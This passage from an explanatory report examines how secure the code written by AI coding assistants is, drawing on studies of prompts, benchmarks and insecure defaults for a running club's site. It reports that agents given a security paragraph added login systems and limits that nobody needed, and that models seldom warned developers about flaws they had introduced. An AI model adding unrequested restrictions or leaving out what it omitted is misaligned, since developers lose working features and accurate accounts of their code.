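With the plain prompt, the models included 47–88% of the controls, and adding the SOC 2 sentence raised this to 86–100%. The sentence named no controls, so the models evidently knew how to add most of the missing ones. The sentence had little effect on the login service. None of the six login programs supported a second login factor or let administrators deactivate an account, and Vanta concludes that a prompt has to name such controls individually.

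The SOC 2 sentence also implied that the program would hold real customers' data. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from mentioning security and how much came from suggesting that the code would be deployed.

The researchers generated only one program for each combination of model, task and prompt. One checklist item is worth about seven points, so small differences between the models may be due to chance, but a rise from 47% to 93% probably isn't. All three models come from one company, and nobody ran the programs. SOC 2 doesn't prescribe technical measures, so the checklist is Vanta's own interpretation of it.

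Vanta also has a commercial interest in the result. With the study, it published an instruction file for coding agents, generated from a set of SOC 2 controls. It hadn't yet tested whether the file works. It did release every prompt, checklist and program, and it reported that two of its first seven predictions were wrong.

### Why some controls appear unprompted

One of the wrong predictions led to the study's most useful idea. The researchers expected the models to protect applications well and cloud infrastructure badly, and they predicted 40–60% for the database configuration. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both scored 77% on it, 30 points more than on the S3 tool, although that task also involved setting up cloud storage.

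Vanta concluded that models include a security control unprompted when it is part of how programmers normally write that kind of code. This can be called the code-idiom hypothesis. A typical login function includes a password hash, so a model writing one includes the hash too. Encryption is one of the named settings in a database configuration, alongside the database's name and size. In S3, by contrast, a program can create a storage area and upload a file with two calls. Each protection takes another call, and the program still works without it.

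The hypothesis fits the three standard examples fairly well. A placeholder and a password hash are both part of lines that the program needs anyway, while Flask's own tutorial sets the signing key to "dev". The hypothesis also suggests that an assistant that hashes passwords may be writing login code the usual way, without judging whether the code will be deployed. The usual way is the same for coursework and for a bank.

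However, the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results of only four tasks, and they say they haven't tested it. The S3 score also understates how well the programs were protected. Since 2023, Amazon has encrypted new storage areas and blocked public access to them by default, so a program that skips those two calls still gets both protections. Counting both items as satisfied raises the score from 47% to 60% and shrinks the gap to 17 points. A platform's secure defaults can therefore protect a developer even if the assistant wrote no code to set them.

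*Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) provides a little direct evidence that models copy the habits in their training data. Xia and Alalfi trained one small model on about 114,000 Python functions and another on the same set without the 6% that a security scanner flagged. When asked for a function that checks whether a user exists in a database, the first model pasted the username into the SQL command, while the second used placeholders. But both functions needed repairs before they would run, and most of the answers to the other four prompts were unusable, so the comparison illustrates the claim more than it tests it.

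### A debugger left on and a database that assumed "dev"

If assistants follow common practice, they will also follow it where it is insecure. Vanta searched the 16 programs by Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 for four dangerous mistakes, such as hardcoded credentials, and found none. It then added five more kinds of mistake, searched the same files again, and found three flaws, all in the document upload pages that the two models wrote from the plain prompt.

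Fable 5's page ran Flask in debug mode, which a program can turn on with one line:

```python
app.run(debug=True)
```

Flask's debugger shows the program's variables and has a console that can run any Python command, so an intruder on a live site could read or delete everything that the program can. The console normally requires a PIN, which makes an attack harder but not impossible. Vanta considers this the most severe flaw in the collection. The other two flaws let anyone download members' documents without logging in, and Opus 4.8's page also listed every stored name and email address.

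Debug mode is helpful on a laptop because it explains errors and restarts the site after each edit. An assistant can keep that benefit by leaving the setting out of the code and telling the developer to start the site with `flask run --debug`. The setting is then part of a command typed on the laptop, so it isn't copied to the server with the code. The developer types a few extra characters, and the assistant doesn't need to know whether the site will go live.

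Opus 5 made none of these mistakes, but its database configuration had a different one. The configuration uses Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud services according to a text file. When someone removes an Amazon-hosted database, Amazon can first save a final snapshot of the data. In simplified form, Opus 5 wrote this:

```hcl
variable "environment" {
  default = "dev"
}

locals {
  is_prod             = var.environment == "prod"
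  skip_final_snapshot = !local.is_prod
}
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the configuration skips the snapshot everywhere except in production. Unless somebody changes the first value, it treats every deployment as non-production. A developer could run it unchanged, fill the database with real members' data, delete the database a year later and find that no final copy exists. Opus 5 documented this behaviour, and the configuration is safe for anyone who reads the documentation and sets the value.

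Here it was unclear whether the code would be deployed, so the model wrote both versions and selected the insecure one, meant for prototypes. As with the fallback signing key "dev", that version applies whenever a developer forgets to say that the site is live.

The cost comparison favours the opposite default, which is to take a final snapshot. Suppose an unneeded snapshot costs the developer of a prototype $2 in storage and waiting time, and a final snapshot lowers the expected loss of a live database by $400. The snapshot is then worth taking if the probability that the database is live exceeds 0.5%. The model could also have left out the default value, and Terraform would then have prompted for one. That prompt works better than a question in the conversation with the assistant, because it appears when somebody is creating a database and knows what it is for.

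The flaw is also hard to find automatically. Vanta's first check searched each program's text for insecure settings, and it passed this file because the file doesn't contain `skip_final_snapshot = true`. Across the first 16 programs, this check disagreed with an AI grader on 27 of 216 judgements. The check was stricter in 21 of those 27, often because it didn't recognize well-written code.

### Whether an empty folder looks like a demonstration

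Every program in the experiment started in an empty folder, without existing code or instructions. Vanta cautions that this may lead a model to treat the task as a demonstration. If so, the low scores partly reflect an assumption that the code won't be deployed, and the same models might do better inside a mature project. The researchers suggest two experiments that could settle this but ran neither. The caution is relevant to the members' site, which also starts in an empty folder.

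*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* tested three agents on writing web applications, either in a project with no other applications or alongside up to five finished ones. The share of new applications that worked and passed every security test rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points when the existing applications were secure and fell by 3.4 points when they were insecure.

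Neighbouring code, whether secure or insecure, makes a folder look more like a real project. If assistants took an empty folder as a strong sign of a demonstration, even insecure neighbouring code should have improved the results somewhat, but it made them worse. If secure and insecure examples have equally strong effects, the mere presence of neighbouring code improved the results by only about half a point, and imitation explains the rest of the change. This inference is rough because the tasks came with detailed specifications, which may have looked professional even in an otherwise empty project.

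### Login systems from other assistants

Singh and colleagues gave the same login request to five set-ups, with assistants from several companies, at four levels of guidance. The basic prompt described only the pages and the database. The second added the word "secure", and the third also included a summary of NIST's guidelines. In the fourth round, the assistant compared its code with the guidelines and added what was missing. Each table cell shows how many of the five programs had the control.

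| Control | Basic | "Secure" | With NIST's guidelines | After self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterized queries | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong password hash | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Account lockout after failed logins | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| CSRF protection | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Content security policy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), another website makes a logged-in member's browser send a request to the club's site, such as one to change the member's password. A content security policy is a header, a line of instructions sent with each page, that tells the browser which scripts it may run. None of the basic programs limited how often someone could guess a password, either.

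Parameterized queries appeared in all 20 programs, even though the researchers had ruled out object-relational mappers, which would have supplied them automatically. The missing protections were mostly application-level controls. Adding the word "secure" to the prompt helped much less than one might expect, perhaps because the word doesn't specify the developer's concerns. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), a separate experiment on 400 applications, examines what else a security prompt changes in the code.

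Even the basic prompt asked for "production-ready" code, so the assistants had no reason to treat the site as an experiment, yet they left out account lockout. A mistaken guess about deployment is therefore unlikely to explain the omission.

Some of the low marks are also too strict. The full evaluation records 18 of the 20 programs as lacking explicit salt generation, but Werkzeug and the other common password functions add a salt automatically. As with Vanta's S3 items, checking for a particular line of code can miss a protection that the platform already provides.

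*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) provides better evidence on unprompted hashing. Ong and Vikati had Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.4) build the same application in two web frameworks, three times each. They gave six prompts in a fixed order, asking first for sign-up and login with a local SQLite database and mentioning production only in the last prompt.

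Both agents hashed passwords properly in all 12 sessions, before anyone had mentioned deployment. Because this happened in every repetition, it looks like a habit. However, the first prompt said that the signing key belonged in an environment variable, which an agent could have taken as a sign of a serious project. The sessions also don't show where the agents would have put the key without that instruction.

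The agents never limited login attempts or added the security headers that the test checked for, even after the request to configure the application for production. Only three sessions produced an application that rejected a one-letter password. The framework mattered more than the agent. On the 25 tests of stated requirements, both agents scored 92–96% with FastAPI and 73–75% with Next.js. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of that gap to checks that FastAPI performs automatically, which again suggests that assistants do best when their tools already include the secure version.

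### Why other tests look much worse

The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) from the security company Veracode gives AI-generated code an average pass rate of 56% on its security test, almost the same as a year earlier. In the test, described in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), models complete 80 short functions in four programming languages. Each function can contain one of four kinds of flaw, the prompts don't mention security, and Veracode's own scanner judges the results.

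The results for each flaw are much more informative:

| Kind of flaw | Share of functions without it |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |

In cross-site scripting, a site puts a visitor's text into a page without making it harmless, so other visitors' browsers run it as code. In log injection, a visitor's text can add false lines to the site's records. A test with only these two flaws would have produced a score of about 14%, and a test with only the other two about 85%. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects Veracode's decision to give all four flaws the same number of tasks.

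A model that completes one function also has less help than a model that writes a whole Flask site. Flask's HTML templates make visitors' text harmless by default by escaping special characters, and the programs that Singh and colleagues tested escaped them in all 20 cases. In a lone function that assembles a page from pieces of text, the model has to add the escaping itself. Veracode also sells the scanner and other tools for checking code, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

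Unlike the code-idiom hypothesis, Veracode's explanation is that a model can recognize an unsafe query from a single line, but has to follow a visitor's text through several functions or files to prevent cross-site scripting. Both explanations predict good results for SQL injection. Veracode's explains the missing S3 protections less well, because they don't depend on where text came from. The code-idiom hypothesis fits the results by programming language fairly well. The Next Web (2026) reported pass rates of 63% for Python and 30% for Java, and Veracode suspects that Java's is lower because models have learned from a lot of old Java code.

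*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports even worse results. Blain and Noiseux gave 500 prompts to each of seven models and found a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 resulting programs. For 1,055 findings, the mathematical solver Z3 produced a specific input that triggers the fault. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the analysis tool used in the study.

The highest rates were for integer arithmetic (87%) and memory allocation (67%). A typical example is this line of C, which reserves memory for `n` whole numbers:

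```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

If `n` is large enough, the result of the multiplication can be too big for the space that stores it. It then wraps round to a small number, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. Python enlarges its numbers as needed and manages memory itself, so this flaw can't occur in the members' site. The solver shows that a dangerous value of `n` exists, but whether an attacker can supply it depends on the rest of the program.

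Differences in programming language don't explain everything. The study also found flaws in 56% of the programs that handle user input, including SQL, and in 44% of those for authentication, including password hashing. One model's query let the researchers extract every record in a test database. These findings contradict the good results from Singh and colleagues and from Ong and Vikati. A likely reason is that the study included older or cheaper models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Its results still have some practical relevance because the developer of a club site may well use a free assistant.

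In a smaller test with 50 prompts, Blain and Noiseux found that explicit security instructions lowered the vulnerability rate by only four points, whereas Vanta's single sentence often added more than 40 points. The two studies measured different things, since Vanta counted missing controls, which a model can add when told that they matter. Blain and Noiseux found almost no change in memory allocation flaws, even though their instruction specifically mentioned the danger of numbers that are too large.

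Newer models do better, but unevenly. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn't a Uniformly Safer Model* reports an August 2026 test in which GPT-5.6 Sol passed 70% of the tasks, two percentage points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Its Python score rose from 70% to 85%, but Java and C# showed no similar gain. In October 2026, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* used BaxBench, a set of server programs with ready-made attacks, and gave no security reminder. Of the programs that worked, 65% withstood every attack when the model answered directly, and 70–75% did when an agent wrote the code. The direct test had only 28 results, so these percentages are approximate.

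The most recent models in any of these tests are Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* tested them and three others on filling in missing parts of real C and C++ projects. Each task was identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was either secure or insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known flaw in 91% of its attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure, and the gap was at least 25 percentage points for every model.

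### Whether careful-looking code makes developers overconfident

A developer who sees hashed passwords and neat placeholders might conclude that the whole site is secure and never ask about limits on login attempts. If so, easy secure defaults could do some harm by hiding the need for controls that take more work.

Perry and colleagues ran an experiment in 2022 with 47 students and professionals. Those who used Codex, then a code-completion model, wrote significantly less secure programs and were more likely to overestimate the security of their code, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). That paper also summarizes two other early studies with less worrying results. One found at most 10% more critical flaws among students with an assistant, and the other found that an assistant improved security on complex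 problems and made no difference on simple ones.

Mousavi and colleagues ran a newer experiment with 44 professional developers. Each completed two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without, and knew that the researchers would evaluate security. None of the programs was fully secure. Participants recognized this after 8 of the 44 tasks without Copilot and 3 of the 44 with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Only two developers deliberately mentioned security in their prompts. Most participants were overconfident with or without Copilot, so Copilot can't be the main cause of the overconfidence. It used GPT-4o at the time, and newer assistants may affect people differently.

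One of the tasks also shows that a secure default can protect people who overestimate their own code. The developers, who had been warned about security, had to write a program that connects securely to a server. Java automatically checks that a server's certificate comes from a trusted source, and only three of the 44 programs disabled that check. Developers had to add their own check that the certificate belonged to the intended server, and none of the programs included one.

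None of these studies tests whether seeing good security practice in one part of the code makes developers careless about the rest. Researchers could test this by showing developers two versions of a site, one with hashed passwords and one without, and recording who notices that both lack limits on login attempts. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) raises the broader possibility that assistants change how people review code, but it is based on interviews and coding sessions with only 15 engineers, too few to show how common this is.

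The secure version's neat appearance could make developers less likely to check it before launch, but the drop would have to be large to cancel the whole benefit. In the earlier examples, a parameterized query and a password hash prevented $2,500 and $1,000 in expected losses on a live site. Suppose both versions have other flaws that add $5,000, and a careful check before launch would fix everything. If half of developers would check the quick version, its average loss is $4,250. The secure version's average loss is that high only if its neat appearance lowers the share who check from 50% to 15%. A drop that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could still cancel part of the benefit.

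Assistants can reduce the risk by saying what they have left out, such as a limit on failed logins, but at present they seldom do. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in 11.8% of the vulnerable programs it had just written, Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models never did. When the researchers asked three of the models to review their own vulnerable programs for bugs, they identified the flaw in 64–76% of cases. The models could therefore often have warned the developer, who has no reason to ask for a review if they think the site is finished.

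## When the secure version makes the application more complex

To limit failed logins, a site has to count the failures, store the count, decide when to refuse a visitor, and let members back in afterwards. Application-level controls like this take longer to set up than a placeholder or a password hash, and they can break features that worked before. For many of them, the assistant does have to consider how likely the code is to be deployed.

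### How one condition grows into a system

Suppose the running club adds a page where members post their training runs and can rename them later:

```python
db.execute("UPDATE runs SET title = ? WHERE id = ?", (title, run_id))
```

The placeholders prevent SQL injection. But the site finds the run by a number that the browser sends, so a member who changes that number can rename somebody else's run. A per-row access rule prevents this:

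```python
db.execute("UPDATE runs SET title = ? WHERE id = ? AND member_id = ?",
           (title, run_id, session["member_id"]))
```

This works only if the table records who posted each run, so it is more than a line-level control. Every other query that reads or changes private rows needs a similar condition, including any added later. If organizers should be able to correct other people's entries, the site also needs roles and a page for assigning them. The code is easy to write, but somebody has to decide who may do what, and the assistant can't work that out from the request.

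Other controls add complexity in the same way. To prevent cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a site can put a long random token in a hidden field of each form and reject any submission that lacks it. Multi-factor login requires something besides the password, usually a short-lived code from the member's phone. Key management here means using a secrets manager.

The table's times and losses are guesses for the club's site. They use the same $120 an hour as before and assume the site already has the three cheap controls.

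| Control | What the developer has to add | What can break | Cost | Loss prevented if live | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRF tokens | A hidden value in every form and a check on every submission | Forms without the value stop working | 20 minutes, $40 | $400 | 10% |
| Limit on failed logins | A stored count, a waiting period and a way to reset it | Members can't log in | 30 minutes, $60 | $500 | 12% |
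| Per-row access rules | An owner for each row, a condition in each query, roles for exceptions | Organizers can't correct entries | 1 hour, $120 | $1,500 | 8% |
| Multi-factor login | A sign-up step, a second login page, recovery codes | Members who lose their phones can't log in | 8 hours, $960 | $600 | Not worthwhile even if live |
| Key management | A separate key store, permissions and a replacement routine | The site stops if it can't reach the store | 4 hours, $480 | $100 | Not worthwhile even if live |

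These results are much more sensitive to errors than those for the parameterized query. If the loss estimates are ten times too high, the threshold for access rules rises to 80%, and a limit on failed logins costs more than it saves even on a live site. The results also depend on what data the site stores. If it stored patients' records and multi-factor login prevented $20,000 in losses, the threshold for multi-factor login would be about 5%.

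Limits on failed logins can also lock out legitimate users. If the site counts failures per account, anyone can lock a member out by typing wrong passwords under that member's name. If it counts them per network address, everyone in the same office may share a count, and one person who forgets a password can lock out the rest. A developer who tests the page alone on a laptop won't see either problem.

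The tokens, the login limit and the access rules together take nearly two hours, so asking one question about deployment can be worth the interruption here.

### 400 applications with and without a security paragraph

An agent can write all these controls much faster than a person, so a developer might ask for all of them at once. Darko Andročec tested such a request in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. He wrote 100 specifications for web applications, from single-purpose tools to platforms with several user roles, and finalized them before generating any code. Claude Code (with Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) each implemented every specification twice, producing 400 applications.

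One prompt contained only the specification and a request for a program that runs. The other added a paragraph of mandatory security requirements, including the three standard examples as well as CSRF protection, access control, input checks, secure cookies and security headers. Several scanners then examined the source code of all 400 applications and probed the 392 that responded to requests.

| Measure | Plain prompt | With security paragraph |
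|---|---|---|
| All findings | 4,019 | 2,702 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity advisories about outside packages | 198 | 344 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

Andročec estimates that the paragraph lowered the number of findings by 35% (95% confidence interval 29–40%), after adjusting for the agent, the language and the complexity of the task. The reduction was about the same for both agents. It seemed somewhat smaller for complex applications than for simple ones, but the data don't establish this difference.

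The agents also built more, and the average number of direct dependencies (packages of outside code that the application lists as necessary) roughly doubled. One specification described a page with no database that asks for a visitor's name and says hello. The secure version of its prompt still required hashed passwords and rules to stop users from accessing each other's data.

The clearest evidence of unnecessary work comes from applications for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on a server. Andročec could compare 38 pairs of applications built from the 20 Node.js specifications that mentioned no users, accounts, roles or sessions. With the security paragraph, 36 of the 38 applications (95%) listed a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 (45%) without it. Some of these packages may have had another use, such as remembering a visitor's settings, but that can hardly explain the difference.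 The agents seem to have read "hash passwords" as a request for a feature that needs passwords.

Generating the extra code was fairly quick. The median time rose from 180 to 350 seconds for Claude Code and from 129 to 168 seconds for Codex. At $120 an hour, the added wait would cost less than $6 of a developer's time. The extra code creates more work later, because somebody has to understand the login system, work around it and keep its packages up to date for as long as the application runs.

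### Why the number of package warnings rose

An advisory is a public notice that a package has a known vulnerability. High-severity advisories rose by 146 while serious findings in the applications' own code fell by 49, so a developer who looked only at the total would think the security paragraph had made things worse.

Andročec found that 124 of the 344 advisories in the secure versions also appeared in the plain version of the same application. The other 220 all came through three packages that the plain version didn't use: bcrypt, which hashes passwords, connect-sqlite3, which stores sessions, and sqlite3, a database driver. Installing any of them also installs tools for compiling code, and the vulnerabilities were in those tools. A visitor to the finished site probably couldn't reach most of these vulnerabilities, but they could matter on the computer that installs the packages.

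In the 86 pairs of Node.js applications that listed their packages in both versions, the number of direct dependencies grew 2.2-fold and the number of high-severity advisories grew 1.8-fold. Advisories increased because the agents added more packages; the average package had no more high-severity advisories than before.

Many of these warnings were avoidable, because packages such as bcryptjs and better-sqlite3 do the same jobs without the compiling tools. The 12 applications that used only such alternatives had no high-severity advisories, while the 67 that used at least one of the three problem packages had an average of 5.1. This result is promising but still needs a proper test, because Andročec made the comparison after seeing the data and Claude Code wrote 11 of the 12 applications that used only alternatives. He suggests repeating the experiment with a prompt that names the packages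 to use.

The club's site needs no new package because it hashes passwords with Werkzeug. This fits OpenSSF's general advice that assistants should not add an obscure package if the standard library or a well-known package is enough.

Scanner counts are a rough measure of security. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of the findings. More than half came from a scan that only examines an application's responses, and most of the improvement was in problems that such a scan can detect, such as missing headers and cookie settings. The security paragraph named several of these, so the drop in findings partly shows that the agents followed instructions. Such a scan is much less likely to detect that one member can rename another's run.

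The advisory counts also depend on the tools. The scanner for Python packages doesn't report severity, so every high-severity advisory came from Node.js. No tool checked packages for PHP applications. The experiment can't separate the effect of asking for security from the effect of asking for more features. To separate the two, Andročec proposes a prompt that requires the same protections but forbids new packages.

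### Whether security instructions break working features

Reducing findings by a third would not be worthwhile if the application stopped working. Three studies tested the same code for both function and security.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models write small server applications from 28 descriptions in 14 frameworks, then ran functional tests and real attacks on them. It compared three prompts on the stronger models. A general reminder to follow good security practice helped the three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, but made no significant difference to the others. A prompt that named the exact weaknesses each application would face produced the most programs that both worked and were secure, but it generally lowered the number that worked at all.

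They also found that when a model wrote both exploitable and secure working programs for the same task, the secure ones were 5.9% longer on average. The difference was 0.9% for one Python framework and about 10% for two others.

The average combines tasks with very different results. For a calculator that takes a sum as text, secure programs were 15.1% longer. The shortest solution in Python passes the visitor's text to `eval`, which runs it as code, so a visitor can send a command instead of a sum. The secure version has to check the text before evaluating it. Program length also leaves out much of the work a security control requires, such as deciding who may edit what. The models in this test date from early 2025 or before, and current models do far better.

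Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, studied changes to existing software. They collected 186 features that human programmers had once built with a vulnerability, removed the code and asked agents to write it again. In a closer look at one agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, they compared a general reminder with two stronger kinds of help:

| Instructions to the agent | Working | Working and secure |
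|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent picks likely risks from a list first | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the actual risk | 55.4% | 15.1% |

The agent picked an average of 7.2 types of weakness per task, although only 1.1 were relevant, and it often missed the relevant one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent focused so much on security that it overlooked ordinary requirements. Naming the actual risk did less damage, which suggests a long list of possible dangers can be worse than a short relevant one. But the gains were small in both cases, and the model is more than a year old.

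The results look much less encouraging than Andročec's, but the two experiments measured security very differently. Andročec offers another explanation. An agent that builds an application from scratch chooses its cookie settings, headers and error pages, so a security paragraph can influence all of them. In an existing project, someone has already made those choices.

In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, the newest of the three studies (October 2026), Pedro Farinha gave models security requirements for each task. A program selected the requirements from a security manual by matching words in the task description. On 59 short Python tasks, the share of solutions that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%. The number that were both fully working and secure rose from 12 to 18, which could be chance, and the number that passed every functional test fell from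 25 to 20.

He then used 28 of the *BaxBench* applications. When the model answered directly, the requirements raised the share of working programs that withstood every attack from 65% to 86%. But the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

Of the six programs that stopped working, two contained plain mistakes, such as a check that rejected every valid input. The other four were stricter than the task required. One refused to start with an 11-character secret key, and one required passwords of at least eight characters when the test used "pass1". Most people would call both of these changes improvements. Another rejected a login because the request included the member's name as well as the email address and password, which would lock out real members if the login page sent the name.

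The requirements also led to controls that earned no credit on any test. Sixteen of the 28 programs limited how often or how heavily visitors could use them, and five locked accounts after failed logins. No program had either control when the model received no security instructions. Farinha wrote the manual and the selection program himself. He counted these controls by searching the text, which doesn't show that they work.

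His manual normally sorts applications into three levels, each with its own requirements, according to how exposed they are, how sensitive their data is and how much harm a failure would do. The assistant in the members' site example lacks this information. The test tasks don't include it either, so Farinha used the middle level for all of them. An assistant that doesn't know whether code will be deployed would have to guess the level too.

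### Building what nobody needs yet

Programmers warn against this kind of extra work with the slogan "you aren't gonna need it". A feature that nobody needs yet takes time to build, and every later change has to fit around it. The feature may also turn out to be wrong, because nobody knows the real requirements yet. A page for assigning organizer roles is wasted work if the club's developer never invites anyone to the site, and even if the club does adopt the site, it may want team captains instead.

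Unneeded security can also interfere with the main task. In one of Farinha's tests, the task was to write a function that returns the Fibonacci number at a given position. The model that received security requirements wrote a function that rejects any position above 100,000. This limit prevents an attacker from tying up a server with an enormous request, but it also means a student can't use the function to see the 200,000th number on a laptop.

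OpenSSF's warning about irrelevant instructions matters most for a developer who pastes in its whole sample, because the assistant may then try to prevent attacks that can't happen. The sample includes instructions on encrypted storage on phones, signed container images, compiler settings for C and records of how each release was built. An assistant that followed all of it for the club's site would add many security measures that three short pages don't need. OpenSSF recommends that developers extract the parts that apply to their project and keep the instructions short.

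It is often better to leave an application-level control out of a prototype and tell the developer what is missing. The best argument against waiting is that some controls are much harder to add later. A limit on failed logins can wait, because it affects only the login page and takes about half an hour to add at any stage.

Access rules are harder to add later. If the table of runs has no column for the member who posted each one, the developer can add it, but nobody may be able to say who posted the first 300 runs. Someone then has to go through every query and decide who should see or change what. By then, some pages may depend on everyone seeing everything. Securing Moltbook's tables, for example, took several attempts.

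A small extension of the earlier formula shows how much this matters. Let R be the cost of adding the control just before launch, and q, as before, the chance that the developer remembers to do so. If the control costs c0 now whether or not the code goes live, and rL is the loss it would prevent, then adding it now is cheaper above

```
p* = c0 / (q·R + (1 − q)·rL)
```

Suppose developers who postpone a protection remember to add it before deployment nine times out of ten. If access rules cost $120 whether they are added now or later, adding them now is worthwhile only when the chance of deployment is above 47%, so waiting is reasonable for most prototypes. If adding them later takes ten hours and costs $1,200, that threshold falls to 10%. The threshold for the login limit, which costs $60 now or later, is 58%.

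The ten-hour figure is a guess. Menzies and colleagues found that delayed fixes did not generally take more effort, but their data cover mistakes inside finished designs rather than missing ownership records. The data therefore don't show how much more work it takes to add access rules late.

The assistant can often avoid the choice by doing only the part that is hard to do later. Recording `member_id` with each run adds one column and one value, and the developer can read the change in about a minute. The roles and the organizers' page can wait until the club wants them. Access rules may not be written for months, but the database will already have the owner of each run when they are.

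### When a framework or platform does the work

How much work a control takes also depends on whether someone else has already built it. Amazon's S3 storage service has offered to encrypt files and manage the keys since 2011, but for years developers had to turn this on for each storage area and make sure it stayed on. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, made it automatic in January 2023. AWS's *Amazon S3 Encrypts New Objects By Default* says that the change adds no charge, does not reduce speed and requires no action by the customer. A developer who built the same protection alone would have to encrypt each file, store the keys safely and replace them from time to time, which could easily take the four hours in the table. With the default, c0 is zero, and the assistant does not have to decide whether to add encryption.

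Three months later, Amazon made new storage areas harder to expose by accident. They had always started out private, but a developer could make one public by choosing the wrong setting. AWS's *Heads-Up* announced that new areas would also block attempts to make them public. The company had offered this block since 2018, and the change extended it to areas that scripts and programs create.

This default adds work for the minority who want public files, such as a club that publishes race photos. If their script tries to make a new storage area public, Amazon returns an "access denied" error. They have to remove the block first, which takes one more call and permission to make it. This is a good way for a secure default to fail because the developer notices at once and can look up how to change it, whereas an accidentally public folder causes no error.

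A platform can also check whom a new default would affect. In April 2026, Amazon began switching off an older option that let customers supply their own encryption keys. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), the change applies to all new storage areas, but to existing ones only in accounts that hold no files encrypted this way. Amazon can see which accounts those are, but a coding assistant usually can't see who relies on the behavior it is about to change.

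Frameworks can do the same for CSRF protection. Flask supplies none, and its *Security Considerations* explains that the natural place for it is a form validation system, which Flask doesn't have. So developers have to add tokens to every form or install another package. In *Cross-Site Request Forgery* (2025), Filippo Valsorda, who runs an organization that maintains software for the Go language, calls this the main problem with tokens.

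There is now a simpler way. Since 2023, all major browsers have attached a header called `Sec-Fetch-Site` to requests, which shows whether a request came from the same site or from somewhere else. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a reference page for web developers, lists checking it as an alternative to tokens. In Flask, one function can cover every form on the site:

```python
from urllib.parse import urlsplit

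@app.before_request
def reject_other_sites():
    if request.method in ("GET", "HEAD", "OPTIONS"):
        return
    site = request.headers.get("Sec-Fetch-Site")
    origin = request.headers.get("Origin")
    if site:
        allowed = site in ("same-origin", "none")
    else:
        allowed = origin is None or urlsplit(origin).netloc == request.host
    if not allowed:
        abort(403)
```

The function lets through requests that only read a page and refuses any other request that a browser sends from a different site. The last condition handles older browsers and sites without an encrypted connection, where the new header is missing. Existing forms need no changes, and the check also covers forms added later. If the function takes three minutes to read, that time costs $6, and the threshold falls from 10% for tokens to 1.5%.

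The function can still break some logins, because some third-party login services submit a form from their own site, which the function would refuse. Valsorda recommends narrow exceptions for such cases. The function also relies on links never changing anything when opened, so a quick site with a "delete" link would remain exposed. Go's standard library has included a check of this kind since version 1.25, so Go developers only have to switch it on.

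An assistant that starts from an empty folder often chooses the framework and hosting service. That choice can save more work than any security control it writes afterwards, but a hosted login service or database may charge fees and be hard to leave.

Platforms can't supply rules that depend on what the application is for. Amazon can block public access to the club's files, but it can't know that only Anna should download her medical certificate. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* makes this point about the four flaws that Vanta found. An automatic check before deployment could have stopped the database configuration that skipped its final snapshot, but not the two pages that let anyone download members' documents, because only the application's own code determines who may download them.

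A database can still make a missing rule easier to notice. If row-level security is on in Supabase and nobody has written any rules, a visitor's request returns no rows. The developer who builds the page of training runs sees an empty list and has to write a rule before anything appears. Writing the rule takes a few minutes even in a prototype, and the empty list can puzzle a beginner because there may be no error message. But the developer finds out on the first day that somebody has to decide who may see the runs.

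## When the secure version costs running time

The secure version of the members' site hashes passwords with scrypt at a setting that needs 128 MiB of memory. In *The Complete Guide to Password Hashing*, Gupta timed this setting on a 2019 laptop in November 2026 and found a median of 914 milliseconds per hash. A developer who logs in 50 times while trying out the site waits about 46 seconds, or $1.50 of the developer's time. On a live site, every login takes about 0.9 seconds, and the server has to keep up when many members log in at once.

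Most protections that slow a program down have little effect until real traffic arrives, so c0 is close to zero and nearly all the burden is in c1. Setting c0 to zero reduces the earlier comparison to p(rL − c1) > 0. If there is any chance of deployment, this holds exactly when rL is greater than c1. The assistant still doesn't need to know whether the code will be deployed, but it can no longer assume that the secure version is the right one.

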